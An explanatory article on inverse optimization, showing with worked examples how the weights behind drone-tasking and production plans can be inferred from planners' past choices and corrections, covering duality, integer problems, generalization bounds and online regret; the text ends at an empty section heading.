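# Learning planners' objective weights from their past choices through inverse optimization

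## Weights, plans and the problem of finding the weights

Inverse optimization is a set of mathematical methods for inferring the goals behind decisions. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective, a formula that gives every possible decision a score, and looks for the decision that scores best. Inverse optimization starts with decisions somebody has made and looks for an objective, or constraints, under which those decisions are best or nearly best (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). Researchers have used it to estimate what drivers care about in a route and how doctors balance the aims of a radiation treatment.

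A narrower use is in software that assigns tasks to a team of uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground or at sea. The software has to balance conflicting goals, such as covering more ground, burning less fuel and losing fewer aircraft, and someone has to give it a weight for each. People already make these plans by hand or correct the ones the software proposes, and each of their plans reflects some judgement about the relative importance of the goals. Inverse optimization is a way to infer weights from those plans for the software to use.

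### The forward problem

A plan is one complete assignment of vehicles to tasks. In the missions studied in *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (Ramirez-Atencia, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Camacho, 2024), a plan specifies which aircraft do which tasks and in what order, which ground station controls each aircraft, which sensor the aircraft uses at each task, and whether it flies there economically or at full speed. Several aircraft may also split a task.

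Many combinations are impossible or forbidden. A constraint is a rule that no plan may break, however much the plan would gain. For example, an aircraft cannot burn more fuel than it carries, and some tasks have to wait for others. In the monitoring missions of *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025), every task must go to a vehicle with the right sensor, and no vehicle's total mission cost may exceed its own budget.

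The plans that survive the constraints still differ in quality. A criterion is a measurable quality of a plan, and Ramirez-Atencia and colleagues rank plans on eleven of them: finishing time, money, fuel, distance, flight time, the number of aircraft, the number of ground stations, and four measures of risk, such as how close the aircraft come to the ground or to each other. Hours, kilograms and kilometres do not add up by themselves. The usual remedy is to multiply each criterion by a weight, the number saying how much it counts, and to add the results:

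score of a plan = w₁ × criterion 1 + w₂ × criterion 2 + … + wₙ × criterion n

The objective is the weighted sum of the criteria, in which criteria that people want less of, such as losses, have a minus sign. The forward problem is to find the plan that maximizes the objective for given weights without violating any constraint. The software that does this is called the solver.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) set up their robot teams this way. Each robot has a menu of possible paths, and the solver selects one path per robot to maximize a weighted sum of information-gathering goals. The number of combinations grows quickly with team size, so instead of finding the exact optimum, the solver builds a near-optimal plan by adding one path at a time, always the one with the largest gain. A single criterion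 can also be a weighted sum. In *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response*, Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) score how badly each part of a disaster area needs drones with a weighted sum of five features, including victim density and difficulty of access. The weights sum to one.

### A mission with four possible plans

In this invented example, which is small enough to work by hand, a team of drones has to watch an area. Four plans satisfy the constraints. They differ in coverage, measured in points, and in expected losses, the average number of drones the team would lose per mission if it flew the same plan many times. A plan's score is its coverage minus L times its expected losses. Coverage has a weight of 1, so L is the number of coverage points that would make up for losing one drone.

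| Plan | Coverage | Expected losses | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 1.5 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

At L = 1.5, plan B scores 7 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.75 and the solver picks it. At L = 1 the solver would pick plan A, which gives up four drones for the widest coverage, and at L = 3 it would pick plan C, which risks none. The drones, area and threats are the same in all three cases.

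None of the four plans beats another on both criteria, so optimization researchers call them Pareto-optimal. Choosing one requires deciding how much coverage a drone is worth, which the table does not show.

Planners can avoid weights, but each alternative has a drawback. One alternative is to put the goals in strict order. The reference objective in *CC-OPI* (2026), a method for allocating tasks within drone swarms, first maximizes the number of assigned tasks and uses efficiency only to break ties. Nobody has to decide how many kilometres a task is worth, but no saving, however large, can justify dropping a task. In the invented mission, a strict order gives A if coverage comes first and C if losses come first, but never B, the compromise. A cap on losses can produce B, which has the highest coverage, 7 points, among plans that lose no more than two drones. But someone has to choose the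 cap, and that choice implicitly judges how much a drone is worth.

### Why the weights are hard to write down

In most systems, the designers choose the weights before operations begin. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, describe the result as opaque to the person supervising the vehicles and brittle when priorities change. For example, *AGCo-MATA* (2025), a study of joint task allocation for air and ground vehicles, recommends a higher weight on travel time when tasks are urgent. Shi and colleagues describe supervisors in the field who want different paths from those the solver gives them, because the designers overlooked something, new information has come in, or the supervisors' preferences have changed. These supervisors may well know which path they prefer but not how to change the formula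 so that the solver produces it.

The obvious alternative is to ask. Ramirez-Atencia and colleagues report that operators mostly give no preferences in advance, in which case the software can only hand back a pile of Pareto-optimal plans. An earlier version of their system produced hundreds, and a filter brought that down to tens. When operators do state preferences, they tend to do so in words. The system lets them rate each criterion from "very low" to "very high", numbers the ratings 1 to 5, and divides each by the total to get a weight. A "very high" criterion therefore counts exactly five times as much as a "very low" one, a ratio that comes from the numbering of the scale and not from the operator. (The same researchers also tried fuzzy numbers, which treat "high" as a range instead of a point, and expert operators generally gave the resulting rankings better scores.)

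Units cause a subtler problem. The simplest ranking rule in the same study makes hours and kilograms comparable by dividing each criterion by its largest value among the available plans. In the invented mission, with equal weights on coverage and losses, the rule divides coverage by 10 and losses by 4, which makes a drone worth 2.5 points of coverage. If plan A is removed, the largest values become 7 and 1.5, and the same equal weights make a drone worth about 4.7 points. An operator who says that the two goals matter equally therefore hasn't specified how much coverage a drone is worth unless the scale is also fixed.

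Clare and colleagues avoided asking operators for numerical weights because of anchoring, the tendency of people who adjust a number to stay too close to its starting value. In their simulation, one person supervised four vehicles, and some operators could switch five goals on or off, such as area coverage, target tracking and fuel efficiency. A goal that was on got a weight of 1.0, and one that was off got 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which got zero. Operators therefore could not give one goal a relative weight of, say, 1.5. Thirty people took part, mostly students and researchers. Operators who could switch on any combination of goals rated their own performance and confidence highest and kept better track of the mission, but their overall mission performance did not differ significantly from that of operators with fixed weights. The study therefore gives clearer evidence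 that control over the weights helps operators than that it improves plans.

People also pursue objectives they have not been given. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which participants planned a mission for several drones, with instructions to maximize the value of the targets and minimize the time. The version in which participants could not change the weights produced the best plans by those two criteria. Participants said afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered things besides value and time. There were only six participants, so this is no more than weak evidence that a planner's objective can differ from the instructed one even in a simple exercise.

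The same difficulty arises in production planning as with drones. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, worked with planners at the Dow chemical company who decide how long a plant should make each product before switching to the next. They list several reasons why the right objective for such a plan is often unknown: some costs, such as wear on equipment, are hard to quantify; future demand is uncertain; a choice at one plant affects other parts of the company; and often nobody wrote the information down. They identified the goals fairly easily by interviewing a planner, but it remained unclear how far the planners favoured one goal over another when the two conflicted.

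### Reading the weights off past plans

An experienced planner who cannot say how much coverage a drone is worth still chooses plans as if they had a figure in mind. Choosing B over C means accepting 1.5 more expected losses for 3 more points of coverage, and choosing B over A means giving up 3 points to save an expected 2.5 drones. Dixit and colleagues build on this idea by taking the plant's constraints as known, writing the goals from the interview as terms in a weighted sum, and estimating the weights from Dow planners' past plans.

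If a planner on the invented mission saw all four plans and chose B, the inverse question is what weight on each lost drone would make B the best choice. With many missions on file, the question becomes which single set of weights makes all the chosen plans best, or as nearly best as possible. Both questions assume that the planner was at least roughly maximizing a weighted sum of the listed criteria. That may not hold, because the score above deducts as much for the fourth lost drone as for the first, and a planner who has only four may not value them equally.

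The mathematics of inverse optimization began with *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992). Traffic planners have their own figures for the cost of each stretch of road, but the costs drivers perceive are more complex and often different. Burton and Toint's method takes routes that drivers actually use and changes the planners' figures as little as possible until those routes have the lowest cost. The same calculation applies to seismic waves, which reach each observation station by the fastest path through the ground, so geologists can use arrival times to reconstruct how quickly the waves cross each zone of rock. Burton and Toint knew of no earlier method designed for the problem. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) extended the approach from routes to linear programs in general, a large class of problems in which both the objective and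 the constraints are sums of weighted quantities. Early work required the observed decision to be exactly optimal. Later methods, which Chan and colleagues call data-driven, accept many decisions at once and allow for noise and inconsistency, as is necessary when learning from human planners.

Asking planners for their weights has the problems described above. Inverse optimization instead infers the weights from planners' choices, so planners do not have to state any numbers. Revealed preference, a line of work in economics that goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s, also relies on choices, but in its classic form it tests whether any consistent preferences could explain purchases made at varying prices and incomes.

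Imitation learning trains a program to map situations to actions as the expert would, without inferring the expert's objective. Suppose the planner has chosen B, and the next mission offers two new plans, one with 12 points of coverage and 5 expected losses, the other with 9 points and 2 losses. A program that copies choices can only pick the plan that looks more like B. A program that has recovered a weight of 1.5 points per expected loss scores the plans at 4.5 and 6 and picks the second. According to Dixit and colleagues, learning the objective is preferable because people can read it and because it tends to carry over better to situations the expert never faced. Copying has the advantage of not requiring the expert to have been maximizing anything.

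Inverse reinforcement learning also recovers an objective, but from a sequence of actions in which each action changes the situation for the next. It suits problems whose workings are hard to describe in detail, such as flying a helicopter in changing weather, while inverse optimization suits problems where the constraints are known and the decision is a whole plan.

### Whose choices are in the data

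"Planner" here means the person who makes or corrects a plan. In a military setting, that can be any of three people with different jobs.

The commander sets the purpose of the operation and makes the final decision about what matters. According to a Marine Corps University course page, *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names the criteria for comparing courses of action, the broad alternatives from which a detailed plan is developed. The criteria include tempo, risk, logistics and the potential for friendly casualties. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, the staff recommends the criteria and the commander approves them.

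More often, the staff planner chooses the weights. The Army guide allows planners to weight the scores if the commander wants some criteria to have a stronger effect, and it treats the resulting table as a starting point for discussion. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), by a retired major who has taught the Army's planning process, gives planners more freedom. Its method always puts risks to the mission above risks to the force, but whether mission risks count twice or three times as much is "completely at the planner's discretion". In the invented mission, a staff officer would therefore decide how much a drone is worth. Army Chemical Review, a professional bulletin, describes improper weighting as a common mistake, and the Army had to issue a change to its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2016), partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria.

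The vehicle operator works closest to the drones and under the most time pressure, and may never adjust the weights. *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions*, by Mendes Pedro and Schulte, proposes an interface for a helicopter pilot who also directs a group of drones. The pilot picks a broad objective from a menu, such as reconnaissance, then marks the area and sets the accuracy and time wanted. The drones' replacement cost and the level of risk in the area enter the calculation separately. A log of the pilot's menu choices would therefore be good evidence of what the pilot wanted to observe, but almost no evidence of how many drones the pilot would have accepted losing to observe it. If the pilot also rejects a proposed plan for one that covers less ground and loses fewer aircraft, the log contains a trade-off between coverage and losses.

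## How weights are computed from observed plans

Each time a planner chooses one plan over another, the choice limits the weights that could explain it. Enough choices may leave only a narrow range. The calculation is simplest when at least one set of weights makes every observed plan exactly optimal. If a planner's choices contradict each other, the calculation requires other methods, which measure how badly each set of weights fits the choices.

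### Compatible weights

A set of weights is compatible with an observed plan if, under those weights, the plan scores at least as well as every other plan that satisfies the constraints. If x̂ is the observed plan and fᵢ(x) is the value of criterion i in plan x, this means

w₁f₁(x̂) + … + wₙfₙ(x̂) ≥ w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), for every allowed plan x.

The criteria values of any given plan are known, so only the weights are unknown, and each alternative plan adds one linear inequality on them. Chan and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy all of these inequalities the inverse-feasible set.

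In the invented mission, suppose the planner chose plan B, with 7 points of coverage and 1.5 expected losses. Each of the other three plans then limits L, the worth of a drone in coverage points:

| B compared with | Inequality | Limit on L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 − 1.5L ≥ 10 − 4L | L ≥ 1.2 |
| C | 7 − 1.5L ≥ 4 | L ≤ 2 |
| D | 7 − 1.5L ≥ 5 − 0.8L | L ≤ 2.86 |

The planner therefore values a drone at 1.2 to 2 points of coverage. Plan D does not narrow this range because plan C already sets a tighter upper limit.

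With several missions, the weights must satisfy the inequalities from all of them. Suppose the same planner next rejects a plan worth 12 points with 5 expected losses and chooses one worth 9 points with 2. This means L is at least 1, which was already known from the first mission. In a third mission, the planner chooses 9 points with 2.5 expected losses over 6 points with 0.7, accepting 1.8 more losses for 3 more points. L is therefore at most 3 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.67, which narrows the range to between 1.2 and 1.67. A choice between two plans narrows the range only if the difference in points divided by the difference in expected losses falls inside the current range.

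The solver needs one set of weights, not a range. The classical rule, which Burton and Toint used for road costs, takes the compatible weights closest to a starting estimate. If the designers' starting estimate were L = 3, the closest value compatible with the first mission would be 2. At L = 2, however, plans B and C both score 4, so the solver might still return C. The closest compatible weights usually lie on the edge of the range, where the planner's choice only ties for best.

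### Linear problems

Four plans are few enough to compare one by one. But a planner who divides flight hours between two areas can choose any fraction of an hour, so there are infinitely many alternatives and inequalities. Ahuja and Orlin replaced these inequalities with a short list of equations for any forward problem that is a linear program.

Suppose a team has 10 flight hours to divide between a northern and a southern area. The north can use at most 6. The team has 30 units of fuel, and each hour burns 2 units in the north and 3 in the south. The planner assigns 6 hours to the north and 4 to the south. What can we infer from this plan and these limits about w_N and w_S, the weights of an hour in each area?

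Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, which puts a price of zero or more on each constraint. Let p be the price of a flight hour, q the price of an hour of room in the north, and r the price of a unit of fuel. An hour in the north uses up one flight hour, one hour of northern room and two units of fuel, so it costs p + q + 2r. An hour in the south costs p + 3r. The dual problem is to find prices that make the whole stock of resources as cheap as possible while each hour still costs at least as much as its weight. For any such prices, and any plan with n hours in the north and s in the south,

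w_N n + w_S s ≤ (p + q + 2r)n + (p + 3r)s = p(n + s) + qn + r(2n + 3s) ≤ 10p + 6q + 30r.

The left end is the plan's score and the right end is the price of the whole stock, so no plan can score more than the stock's price. By the duality theorem, the best plan's score equals the lowest possible price of the stock, so any plan with that score is optimal.

Complementary slackness is the condition that makes the two ends equal, which requires both "≤" signs to become "=". The first does if every activity in the plan costs exactly its weight, and the second does if every constraint with room to spare has a price of zero.

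The planner's plan uses 24 of the 30 units of fuel, so r = 0. It uses all 10 flight hours and all 6 hours available in the north, so p and q can be any nonnegative numbers. Both areas get some hours, so the costs must equal the weights, which gives w_N = p + q and w_S = p. The compatible weights are therefore all those with w_N ≥ w_S ≥ 0, as one would expect for a planner who fills the north first. This result depends on setting r = 0. With r = 1 and p = q = 0, the weights would be w_N = 2 and w_S = 3, and the planner's plan would score 24 points, while flying all ten hours in the south would score 30.

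The same steps work for any linear program, and they explain why the inverse problem is also a linear program. Complementary slackness requires the product of each constraint's price and its spare room to be zero, which would be a nonlinear equation if both were unknown. In the inverse problem, the observed plan determines the spare room, so the price must be zero wherever there is spare room and is not restricted by this condition elsewhere. The conditions are therefore linear equations in the weights and prices.

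The rule of staying close to the starting estimate can also be written as a linear program, even though it adds up absolute differences. For each weight, the program uses two non-negative variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, and it minimizes the sum of these variables over all weights. If the starting weights are 2 for the north and 3 for the south, the smallest total change that makes the planner's plan optimal is 1, either by raising the north to 3 or by lowering the south to 2. Ahuja and Orlin proved that a rule that minimizes the largest single change can also be written as a linear program. They also showed that, under mild conditions, if a forward problem with a linear objective can be solved efficiently, so can its inverse.

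Weights on broader criteria, such as coverage and losses, are no harder to compute. The value of an hour in the north is then the coverage it yields times one weight, minus the losses it risks times another, so the equations are still linear.

### Ruling out all-zero weights

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every inequality above, but this solution is useless because every plan then scores zero and ties for best. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020) point out in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* that the zero solution is always available, whatever plan the planner chose.

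A program that accepts zero for every weight can hide a real failure. Suppose the planner in the invented mission had chosen plan D. D beats B only if L is at least 2.86, and it beats C only if L is at most 1.25. No positive weights on coverage and losses satisfy both conditions, but zeros do, so the program would report a perfect fit.

*On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) shows that zero can be the only answer even when the weights are chosen to stay close to a starting estimate. This happens when the observed plan lies strictly inside the region of possible plans, so that the planner could have done more of everything. In the flight-hours example, a planner who flies 5 hours in the north and 3 in the south leaves room in every constraint, so all the prices are zero, and therefore so are the weights.

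The remedy is normalization, which fixes the overall size of the weights so that they cannot all be zero. The size can be fixed because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which plan is best. One option is to set a single weight to 1, as the invented mission does with coverage, but that rules out a planner who gives coverage no weight. Another is to require non-negative weights that add up to 1, in which case a range of 1.2 to 2 for L becomes a range of 0.55 to 0.67 for the weight on losses. Under either rule, a program given plan D correctly reports that no weights fit. Normalization does not remove ambiguities other than scale.

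### Assignments with yes-or-no decisions

In most tasking decisions, a drone either gets a task or doesn't, and the pricing argument can then fail badly. Suppose a drone has 10 hours of endurance and two possible tasks, a search and a radio relay, each lasting 6 hours. The drone has time for only one, and the planner assigns the search. The sensible conclusion is that the planner values the search at least as much as the relay.

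Complementary slackness gives a different answer. Four hours of endurance are left over, so an extra hour must have zero value. Any relay with a positive weight would then be worth adding, and the planner did not add this one, so its calculated weight is zero or negative. This result is wrong because the method treats the four spare hours as if they could be used for two-thirds of a relay. Bodur and colleagues warn that ignoring whole-number requirements in this way can produce arbitrarily large errors.

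The prices still work if each vehicle gets exactly one task and no other constraints apply, because the linear program then always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Ahuja and Orlin showed that the inverse of such an assignment problem is another assignment problem, provided that changes to all the coefficients count equally. With fuel budgets or tasks that must wait for one another, a whole-number optimum is generally no longer guaranteed. Problems with whole-number decisions have their own dual, but as Chan and colleagues explain, it needs a function that values every combination of resources instead of one price per constraint. The inverse problem then grows exponentially.

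The practical alternative goes back to the original inequalities and generates them only as needed. Chan and colleagues credit this cutting-plane algorithm to a 2009 paper by Wang. It has four steps:

1. Propose the weights closest to the starting estimate that satisfy every inequality collected so far. In the first round there are none, so propose the estimate itself.
2. Solve the forward problem with the proposed weights.
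3. If the solver's best plan scores no higher than the observed plan, stop. The proposed weights are compatible.
4. Otherwise, add an inequality that requires the observed plan to score at least as well as the plan the solver has just found, and return to step 1.

Each new inequality rules out the weights just proposed and any others that fail for the same reason. In the invented mission with B observed and a starting estimate of L = 3, the solver returns plan C, which beats B 4 to 2.5. The new inequality is L ≤ 2, so the next proposal is L = 2. B now ties with C for the best score, and the algorithm stops after comparing B with only one of its three alternatives. If a planner's file contains many missions, the algorithm solves a forward problem for each and combines the inequalities.

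The algorithm always finishes when the number of possible plans is finite, because a plan cannot beat the observed one again once its inequality is added. But it may take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, and each round requires solving the forward problem in full. Bulut and Ralphs give a theoretical reason why it is hard to check whether any compatible weights lie within a given distance of the estimate. A short list of better plans is enough to prove that none do, but proving that some do requires ruling out every better plan, and no short general proof of that is known.

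Bodur and colleagues tested the classical algorithm on 219 cases built from standard problems in scheduling, production, assignment and similar fields. It solved 66 of them within an hour. In more than a quarter of the cases, it did not generate a single inequality. They improved it by using the fact that step 4 needs only a better plan, not the best one. They first searched among plans that differ little from the observed one, and after five seconds they accepted the best improvement found so far. With these two changes and a further restriction on which decisions the search could alter, the algorithm solved 136 cases. In many of the unsolved cases, the forward problem took far longer to solve as the search widened, and the algorithm must eventually search all the plans to confirm that none is better. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization: An Interior Point Perspective* (2025) combines cutting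 planes with interior-point methods, which work from inside the set of candidate weights, and solves some cases that the earlier method could not.

These tests are harder in one respect than a typical tasking problem because they require inferring a separate coefficient for every decision variable, more than 3,000 on average, while a tasking system may need five or ten weights. Fewer unknowns should mean fewer rounds, but each round still takes as long as solving the forward problem. A solver that finds only near-optimal plans, such as the one Shi and colleagues use for robot teams, may also overlook a better plan in step 3. The algorithm would then stop early and accept incompatible weights.

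### How many plans are enough

Compatible weights explain the plans on file. Whether they predict the planner's next choice depends on how many plans there are. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, proved a limit on the error. Let d be the number of weights and T the number of observed plans. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the chance that the planner's choice in a new mission is not among the best plans under the learned weights is at most

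(2 ÷ T) × (d + ln(1/β)).

For five weights and 95 per cent confidence, 100 plans guarantee an error rate of at most 16 per cent, and 320 plans lower that limit to 5 per cent. These figures come from a simplified form of a sharper condition, under which 181 plans are enough for the 5 per cent guarantee. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the number of plans needed.

The bound comes from treating each mission as a random constraint on the weights. A rule that picks one set of weights from the compatible range, such as the one with the smallest L, depends on only a few missions. In the three-mission example, the smallest L is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 without the second and third missions. With d weights, at most d missions can affect the choice. A new mission can contradict the learned weights only if it would have been one of those few, and if missions arrive at random, the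 chance of that is roughly d in T.

The bound applies to choices, not to the weights themselves. If a planner only faced missions like the first one, any L strictly between 1.2 and 2 would predict every choice, so the data could not be used to tell whether a drone was worth 1.3 points or 1.9.

A prediction can count as correct even when the solver returns a different plan. At L = 2, the planner's choice B counts as correctly predicted because it ties for best, but the solver may return C. Fatemi and colleagues avoid ties by choosing weights from the middle of the compatible set. They require the observed plan to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two plans. In the invented mission, this gives an L of about 1.53, at which B is the only best plan. The same number of observations then guarantees the same error rate for the plan the solver returns. In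 their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, this rule made the fewest errors.

Fatemi and colleagues proved that, for any learning rule, some problems need a number of plans proportional to d divided by the error rate. No method can therefore improve on this scaling in general, though particular problems may be easier.

The method assumes that the planner maximizes a weighted sum of exactly the listed criteria, never makes a mistake, and has a single best plan in every mission. It also assumes that observed and future missions are independent draws from the same distribution. Weights learned from peacetime exercises are therefore not guaranteed to hold in combat, where the threats and the value of a drone may be quite different. Fatemi and colleagues name noisy choices as a problem for future work.

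### Updating after every plan

A tasking system in use receives plans one at a time. In the online version of the problem, the solver proposes a plan for each mission using its current weights, the planner chooses a plan, and the software adjusts the weights before the next mission.

The simplest adjustment changes each weight by a fraction of the difference between the two plans on that objective. Suppose the current weights are 1 for coverage and 3 for losses, so that the solver proposes C and the planner chooses B. B has 3 more points of coverage and 1.5 more expected losses. With a fraction of 0.2, the weight on coverage rises by 0.6 to 1.6, and the weight on losses falls by 0.3 to 2.7. The weight on losses is now about 1.69 times the weight on coverage, which is inside the compatible range, and the solver would propose B if the mission came up again. When the planner chooses the plan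 the solver proposed, the weights stay the same.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which the solver's proposals fall short of the planner's choices, scored with the planner's true weights. Nobody observes these weights, but limits on regret can still be proved. According to *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026), the first online methods allowed regret to grow with the square root of the number of missions, and later ones with its logarithm. In both cases the average shortfall per mission approaches zero, but the total can grow without limit. Limits that did not grow with the number of missions were either exponential in the number of weights or required the set of plans to have a special structure, as in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026).

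That changed in September 2026, when *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, by Cai, Gupta and colleagues, gave a fast method whose total regret is at most proportional to d, however many missions follow. An AI system called Cogentic, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the method and its proof from a single prompt. The method records which combinations of weights earlier disagreements have tested. It adjusts the weights more in untested directions and less in others, so a disagreement over losses barely changes a balance between coverage and fuel that earlier missions have settled.

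The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the limit to a multiple of √d, the lowest rate any method can achieve. The multiple is about two million, and the method has no proven practical running time. In October, Gupta and colleagues reached the same rate with a multiple below 13 and one forward problem per mission. They changed the method of Cai and colleagues so that it cancels the record of an old disagreement once the weights have moved far from their values at the time.

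For five weights, Gupta and colleagues' limit on the total shortfall is less than 29, on a scale where the worst possible proposal in a single mission has a shortfall of 2. The total over a system's whole life is therefore less than that of 15 worst-case proposals. This holds for any sequence of missions, even if future missions do not resemble past ones. However, there could still be infinitely many wrong proposals with very small shortfalls. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proved that the number of wrong proposals is also finite when the decisions are whole numbers and the planner always has a single best plan.

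These methods can do better in the long run than always choosing compatible weights. Fatemi and colleagues found problems in which regret grows with the logarithm of the number of missions for any rule that picks weights from an extreme corner of the compatible set. This result does not apply to the methods of Cai and Gupta, because they never rule out any weights. Their methods also have an explicit set of weights before each mission, which a commander could read, while Sakaue's method recommends plans without committing to any weights.

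The planner's plan does not have to be optimal. The proofs of Cai and Gupta require only that it be at least as good as the solver's proposal, judged by the planner's own weights, and they measure regret against the plan the planner actually chose. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) also covers planners who sometimes do worse than the proposal, with a limit on regret that rises with the size of their errors. A planner who starts from the solver's proposal and changes it only for the better always meets Cai and Gupta's condition.

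## Learning from corrections to a proposed plan

A correction is a change that a planner makes to a plan the solver has proposed. It shows that the planner preferred the changed plan to the proposed one at that moment. A demonstration, which is a plan the planner makes unaided, can show more, but only if we assume the planner compared it with every other possible plan. If plan B in the invented mission is treated as a demonstration, then L, the worth of a drone in coverage points, is between 1.2 and 2. If the planner only replaced the solver's plan A with B, the correction implies only that L is at least 1.2. The upper limit comes from comparing B with plan C, which the planner may never have looked at.

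The solver proposes the plan that scores best under its current weights, so a planner who changes the plan either disagrees with those weights or knows something they leave out. A demonstration, by contrast, may only confirm those weights. Corrections also arise during ordinary work, while demonstrations require someone to plan whole missions by hand.

### The minimal-change rule

One way to use a correction is to make the smallest change to the current weights that would lead the solver to return the corrected plan. This is the classical rule from the previous section, with the current weights as the starting estimate.

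Suppose L is 1. Plan A scores 6 and plan B scores 5.5, so the solver proposes A, but the planner substitutes B. The two plans score the same when 10 − 4L = 7 − 1.5L, which gives L = 1.2 and a score of 5.2 for each. Any value of L from 1.2 to 2 would make B a best plan, so the rule sets L to 1.2, the value in that range closest to 1.

Because the rule stops at the edge of the compatible range, A and B tie and the solver may propose A again. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting weights. Starting from L = 3, the same preference for B gives L = 2, so two systems learning from the same planner could assign a drone different values, 1.2 points in one and 2 in the other.

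Requiring B to beat A by a margin removes the tie. With a margin of half a point, L rises to 1.4, where B scores 4.9 and A scores 4.4. But a margin of 2.5 points would raise L to 2.2, where the solver would propose C. No value of L puts B more than 0.75 points ahead of both A and C. A suitable margin therefore depends on the mission, and the correction doesn't show how much better the planner thought B was.

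In *Inverse Submodular Maximization*, Shi and Sukhatme (2024) give the main argument for changing the weights so little. The existing weights embody expertise and historical data, and a few suggestions are not enough reason to discard the weights. This argument is only as strong as the case for the existing weights. The reason for the correction also matters. An oversight in the original design is a reason to change the weights permanently, but new information may not be. If a planner reroutes a drone because of a radio report about a blocked road, the software should update its map, but the minimal-change rule would instead change how much some goal counts in every later mission.

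A planner can also correct a plan because of a criterion missing from the solver's objective, such as noise over a village. Adjusting the existing weights may then reproduce the corrected plan for the wrong reason. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) lets users criticize a plan as well as improve it, and adds criteria based on their criticisms.

### Corrections to a plan built step by step

The rule is harder to apply when the solver does not find the exact optimum. Shi and Sukhatme use the greedy solver described earlier, which adds one robot's path at a time. The goals they optimize are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns, so a robot adds no more to a large team than to a smaller one. Inverse submodular maximization is the problem of finding the smallest change to the current weights that makes this solver return the planner's plan. That plan may not be the best one possible under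 the new weights.

Suppose the planner wants one robot on path p and another on path q, and the solver must pick p first. Then p's gain must be at least as large as that of every other path available to either robot. Once p is in the plan, q's gain must be at least as large as that of every other path still available. Each gain is a weighted sum of known quantities, so each comparison is a linear inequality on the weights. Finding the closest weights that satisfy all of these inequalities is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

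However, a planner's finished plan doesn't show the order in which a greedy solver should build it. If p alone would gain 6 points on a northern goal and q alone 5 points on a southern one, p can come first only if 6w_N ≥ 5w_S, and q can come first only if 5w_S ≥ 6w_N. The comparisons at the second step also depend on the order. Weights are acceptable if they satisfy all the inequalities for at least one order. Two robots have two possible orders, but eight have 40,320. The direct approach gives every order its own yes-or-no variable and inequalities, so the problem soon becomes too large for the computer's memory.

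Shi and Sukhatme avoid listing the orders with a branch-and-bound search, which builds an order one path at a time:

1. Try each path in the planner's plan as the first pick, and compute the smallest weight change that this pick alone would require.
2. Extend the cheapest beginning by one more path, and repeat until the order is complete. The weight change it requires becomes the one to beat.
3. Go back to the other beginnings. Discard any that no weights can satisfy or that already require a larger change, and extend the rest.

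Discarding a beginning is safe because adding paths only adds inequalities, so the required change can never shrink. With eight robots, discarding one first pick removes 5,040 orders. The search always finds the smallest change if one exists, but in the worst case it must go through every order.

The longer version of the work by Shi and colleagues also covers several corrections made at the same time. In one example, each robot has 15 possible paths, and the robots watch for three kinds of event, a, b and c. Two corrections imply that c matters more than a and b, and a third implies that a and c both matter more than b. There may be no weights that reproduce every correction, so the method looks for a compromise that keeps three quantities small: the change in the weights and two measures that depend only on the resulting plan. It builds plans path by path, tries random ways of completing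 them, and concentrates on plans that no other plan beats on all three quantities. The search is approximate, and the compromise may be a plan that nobody suggested.

Shi and colleagues used only simulated corrections in their tests. They drew random weights to represent the planner's true preferences, generated corrections from them, and compared the robots' paths with those the true weights would have produced. With four goals, branch and bound came much closer to the true paths than ignoring the corrections, adjusting each weight in steps of 0.02, or trying random weights. In most of the 200 cases they generated with simultaneous corrections, their method did better than the stepwise adjustment on all three measures. Branch and bound also found the same smallest change as the commercial optimization program Gurobi, but Gurobi became impractical with more than seven robots.

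Another simulation imitated a soil survey with 40 sites. The simulated planner first wanted to reduce uncertainty about moisture and strength, then to test one hypothesis about how the two are related, and then another. Shi and colleagues took this sequence from earlier studies of how people choose where to sample. Two corrections were enough to keep the robots close to the paths the planner wanted, and without them the robots strayed far.

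These results show that the method can follow a planner whose choices fit the formula exactly. They are weaker evidence about human planners, whose corrections may not fit any weights.

### Corrections that reflect a view of risk

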